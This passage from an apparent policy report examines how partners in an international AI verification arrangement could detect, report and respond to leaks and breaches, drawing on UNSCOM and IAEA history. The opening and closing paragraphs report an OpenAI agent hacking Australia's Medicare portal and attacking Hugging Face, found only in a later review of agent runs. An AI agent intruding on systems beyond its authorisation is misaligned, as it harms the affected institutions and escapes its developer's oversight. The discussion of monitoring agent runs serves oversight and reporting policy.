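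Only a duty to search can make a developer find a breach sooner. OpenAI found this one in a review of past agent activity that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If the company had routinely reviewed each week's runs and found the breach, the Australian government could have known by the end of June. Weekly reviews would be expensive, since the review that found the breach covered billions of runs, but a developer could start with runs in which an agent had contacted a government site or met a refusal.

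The choice of address also delayed the news. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. With a 72-hour deadline and the same inbox, the office would have heard around 24 August. With the same deadline and a duty officer under orders to call the office at once, it would have heard on 15 August, 35 days earlier than it did. To arrange this, a partner only needs to provide a phone number for the duty officer.

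The agreement must also define when the reporting period starts. Services Australia needed five days to confirm the flaw even after OpenAI had described it. If the period started at confirmation, a party could delay its report by investigating slowly, so the period should start when the party first records a suspicion.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why. So until September, only OpenAI, the party responsible, knew about it. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Partners can avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand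 who will make a leak public.

### Marked copies

OpenAI could trace the Medicare breach to its own agent, but a leak is harder to trace when nine governments hold the document. The project can give each reader a slightly different version, with a synonym in one sentence or a changed line break in another, so that a leaked copy would point to its reader. Two options at each of seven places in the text produce 128 versions, enough for a cleared team of 90.

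A leaker may publish only an excerpt, so the document needs many more than seven marks. Suppose the project sets each mark at random and the excerpt contains ten of them. The chance that at least one of the 89 innocent readers has a copy with the same ten marks is about 8%. If the excerpt contains 20 marks, the chance falls to about 1 in 12,000.

Two readers who compare their copies can find the differences and mix them. Rewriting the text with an AI model removes most marks in the wording. The project could also vary unimportant figures, but it must never alter a test result that ministers will vote on. Marks in weights are fragile too. A developer can mark each copy by changing the last digits of some of its numbers, but a thief may erase these changes by compressing the model or training it further.

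A match shows which copy was leaked but doesn't prove who leaked it. Someone may have hacked the reader's computer, or photographed the document on a colleague's desk to cast suspicion on that colleague's government. Before accusing anyone, investigators should check the match against the access log and the reading room's entry records.

### How American intelligence used the UN inspectors

The verifier may see more than any single member, so a leak investigation should also cover its staff and equipment. The clearest warning is the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which began inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 and which American intelligence used in two ways.

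UNSCOM's leaders knew about one operation, Shake the Tree, which listened to the radios Iraq used to coordinate hiding weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes how Washington gave UNSCOM the information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said the information also helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, reported that American officials called such intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission.

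UNSCOM did not know about the other operation, which Gellman (1999) revealed in the Washington Post. UNSCOM's inspectors used to drive out to Iraqi sites to collect the tapes from its cameras. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in the stations to intercept the Iraqi army's communications. Those messages generally had nothing to do with banned weapons. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman but not Rolf Ekeus, the chairman, or his successor, Richard Butler. Officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms inspections and thought it unlikely to be discovered.

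The US government confirmed the radio interception but not the hidden antennas. Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials, and Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents were always taking the relay stations apart. If Gellman's account is correct, allowing a host to examine the verifier's equipment isn't enough to expose a hidden function.

UNSCOM's technicians had detected unexplained bursts of radio signals whenever American U-2 spy planes flew over, but couldn't identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted signals and reported his suspicion that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters. Britain intercepted his report and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency about it, but got no explanation. A verifier needs its own security staff who can investigate such signs and dismantle any device, including one donated by a powerful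 member.

Iraq had already stopped the inspections when these reports appeared, but the reports made UNSCOM's work harder to resume. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that in March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. An AI verifier should apply the same rule to the people who install and repair its meters, since UNSCOM's problem lay with its technicians.

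### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran accuses the IAEA of similar conduct on much weaker evidence. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked its nuclear sites, Iran released documents that allegedly showed the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, cooperating with Israeli officials since 2016 (Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025)). Grossi took over the agency only in December 2019, so the oldest documents are little evidence of how it handled secrets under him. After the attacks, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament claimed that Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists (Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025)). In November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that only the IAEA had held information about the first site struck, a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor (Iran International's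 *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility*).

Grossi called the accusations "lies" at the agency's board meeting that month and said that the sites were publicly well known, the Jerusalem Post reported. Israel also had its own sources. Its intelligence service raided Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and supplied much of what the IAEA knows about the programme. Iran has published no proof that the agency passed on secrets. Grossi's reply doesn't rule out a leak, though, because a building's layout can be secret even when its location is public.

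The IAEA has admitted one lapse. After inspecting the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took pages describing part of the interior to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's working area at the plant. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day. It regretted the oversight but said that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that no breach of confidentiality had occurred. Iran called it a breach and withdrew its approval of both inspectors. American aircraft bombed Fordow less than six weeks after the inspection. There is no sign that the pages played a part, but the timing explains why Iran would not treat their removal as a clerical error. An agreement that counts any unauthorized access or removal as an incident avoids a dispute over whether a breach occurred.

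Information may also have leaked in the other direction. The IAEA reported on 31 May 2025 that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents (Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025)). Iran rejected a passage of that report, apparently this one, as slander (IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). A host that reads its inspectors' files learns what they suspect and where they will look next.

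Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July 2025. By early September, inspectors had not seen its highly enriched uranium for more than two and a half months. They later returned to undamaged sites but still had no access to the damaged ones, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The bombing explains much of this breakdown, so the accusations alone did not cause it, but Iran has continued to make them since the war. In September 2026 an Iranian spokesman argued that Tehran shouldn't have to supply all information if the agency couldn't protect it (Anews' *Iran nuclear agency spokesman says Tehran has ‘no trust’ in IAEA chief* (2026)). In November Eslami again accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, as Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reported.

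A host that wants inspectors to leave has a motive to accuse them of leaking, even if they have not. An AI agreement can weaken that motive by naming a substitute verifier that takes over within days, so that an accusation does not suspend the checks. Meanwhile, an outside panel could read the first verifier's access logs to establish who had opened the files in question, though not what those people later repeated from memory.

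### Managed access

One way to reduce the risk of a leak is to restrict what inspectors see. In the early 1980s, the United States, Japan, Australia and Urenco's three governments worked out rules with the IAEA and Euratom, Europe's nuclear inspectorate, for inspecting enrichment plants. Inspectors had to enter the centrifuge halls to check that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium. The operators feared this would expose centrifuge secrets, the same ones A. Q. Khan had taken in the 1970s.

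Under these rules, inspectors may ask to enter a hall without warning a limited number of times a year, and the operator must admit them within two hours. That is enough time to cover sensitive parts but far too little to reconnect the pipes of a whole hall. The inspectors follow an agreed route, look at the pipework and take agreed measurements. This kind of arrangement is known in later treaties as managed access.

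In a data centre, the operator could use the two hours to switch off screens and cover the labels and cabling that show how a tenant connects its chips. The inspectors would choose which racks to open and would check the serial numbers inside against their records. An operator couldn't bring back thousands of chips it had sold in that time, but it could stop a forbidden training run in seconds, so a visit wouldn't show what the chips were computing an hour earlier. To check that, the verifier needs log fingerprints that it received before announcing the visit.

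Managed access limits what inspectors learn by looking, but it would not have stopped the antennas in Iraq. The operator should therefore apply it to equipment too, allowing in only devices of an agreed design and, when a device leaves, keeping any part that could have stored data.

### Whether to cut off the partner

By the time the members decide on a response, it is too late to recover the leaked secret. Suspending the partner that leaked it can only protect secrets it has not yet received and discourage other members from leaking. The members also lose the benefits of sharing with that partner.

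Suppose that sharing with a partner brings the others $100 million a month and that a second leak would cost them $2 billion. Pausing the sharing for a month is worthwhile if the chance of another leak in that month is above 5%, even without counting deterrence. That chance may well be higher while nobody knows the source of the first leak, and much lower once investigators have closed a hacked account. A sensible default is an automatic 30-day pause that ends unless the members vote to renew it.

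Expulsion is a stronger warning to the other members, but it becomes riskier the longer the partnership has lasted, because the expelled government still holds years of secrets. It is still formally bound to protect them, but it has lost the future benefits that made doing so worthwhile. A government that leaked one report on purpose may leak the rest once it is expelled. The members can avoid this by withholding the type of information that leaked and anything more sensitive, while leaving the partner enough access that it would not want to lose the remainder. Expulsion makes sense when the partner has already passed on the most valuable things it had, or when its government ordered the leak and would do so again.

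Close allies often keep cooperating even when one withholds information from the other. After the National Security Agency failed to answer Britain's question about Baghdad, the two countries continued to exchange intelligence. An American official told Gellman that neither country tells the other everything. That tolerance depends on decades of mutual benefit, which a new hosting arrangement doesn't have.

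If investigators never find the source of a leak, the members won't know which government to suspend. With nine equally likely suspects, expelling one would have an eight-in-nine chance of punishing an innocent government. It is fairer, and probably safer, to temporarily restrict what every member receives, for instance by moving documents from ministries back to the project's reading room.

A suspended partner also needs a way to return. OpenAI restored limited access to its model, under continued monitoring, after testing the new safeguards on situations where the model had misbehaved. The members could similarly start by sending the partner marked reports of little value and watching for several months to see whether any surface. During the suspension, inspectors should keep checking the partner's chips so that the members still know what the partner is training.
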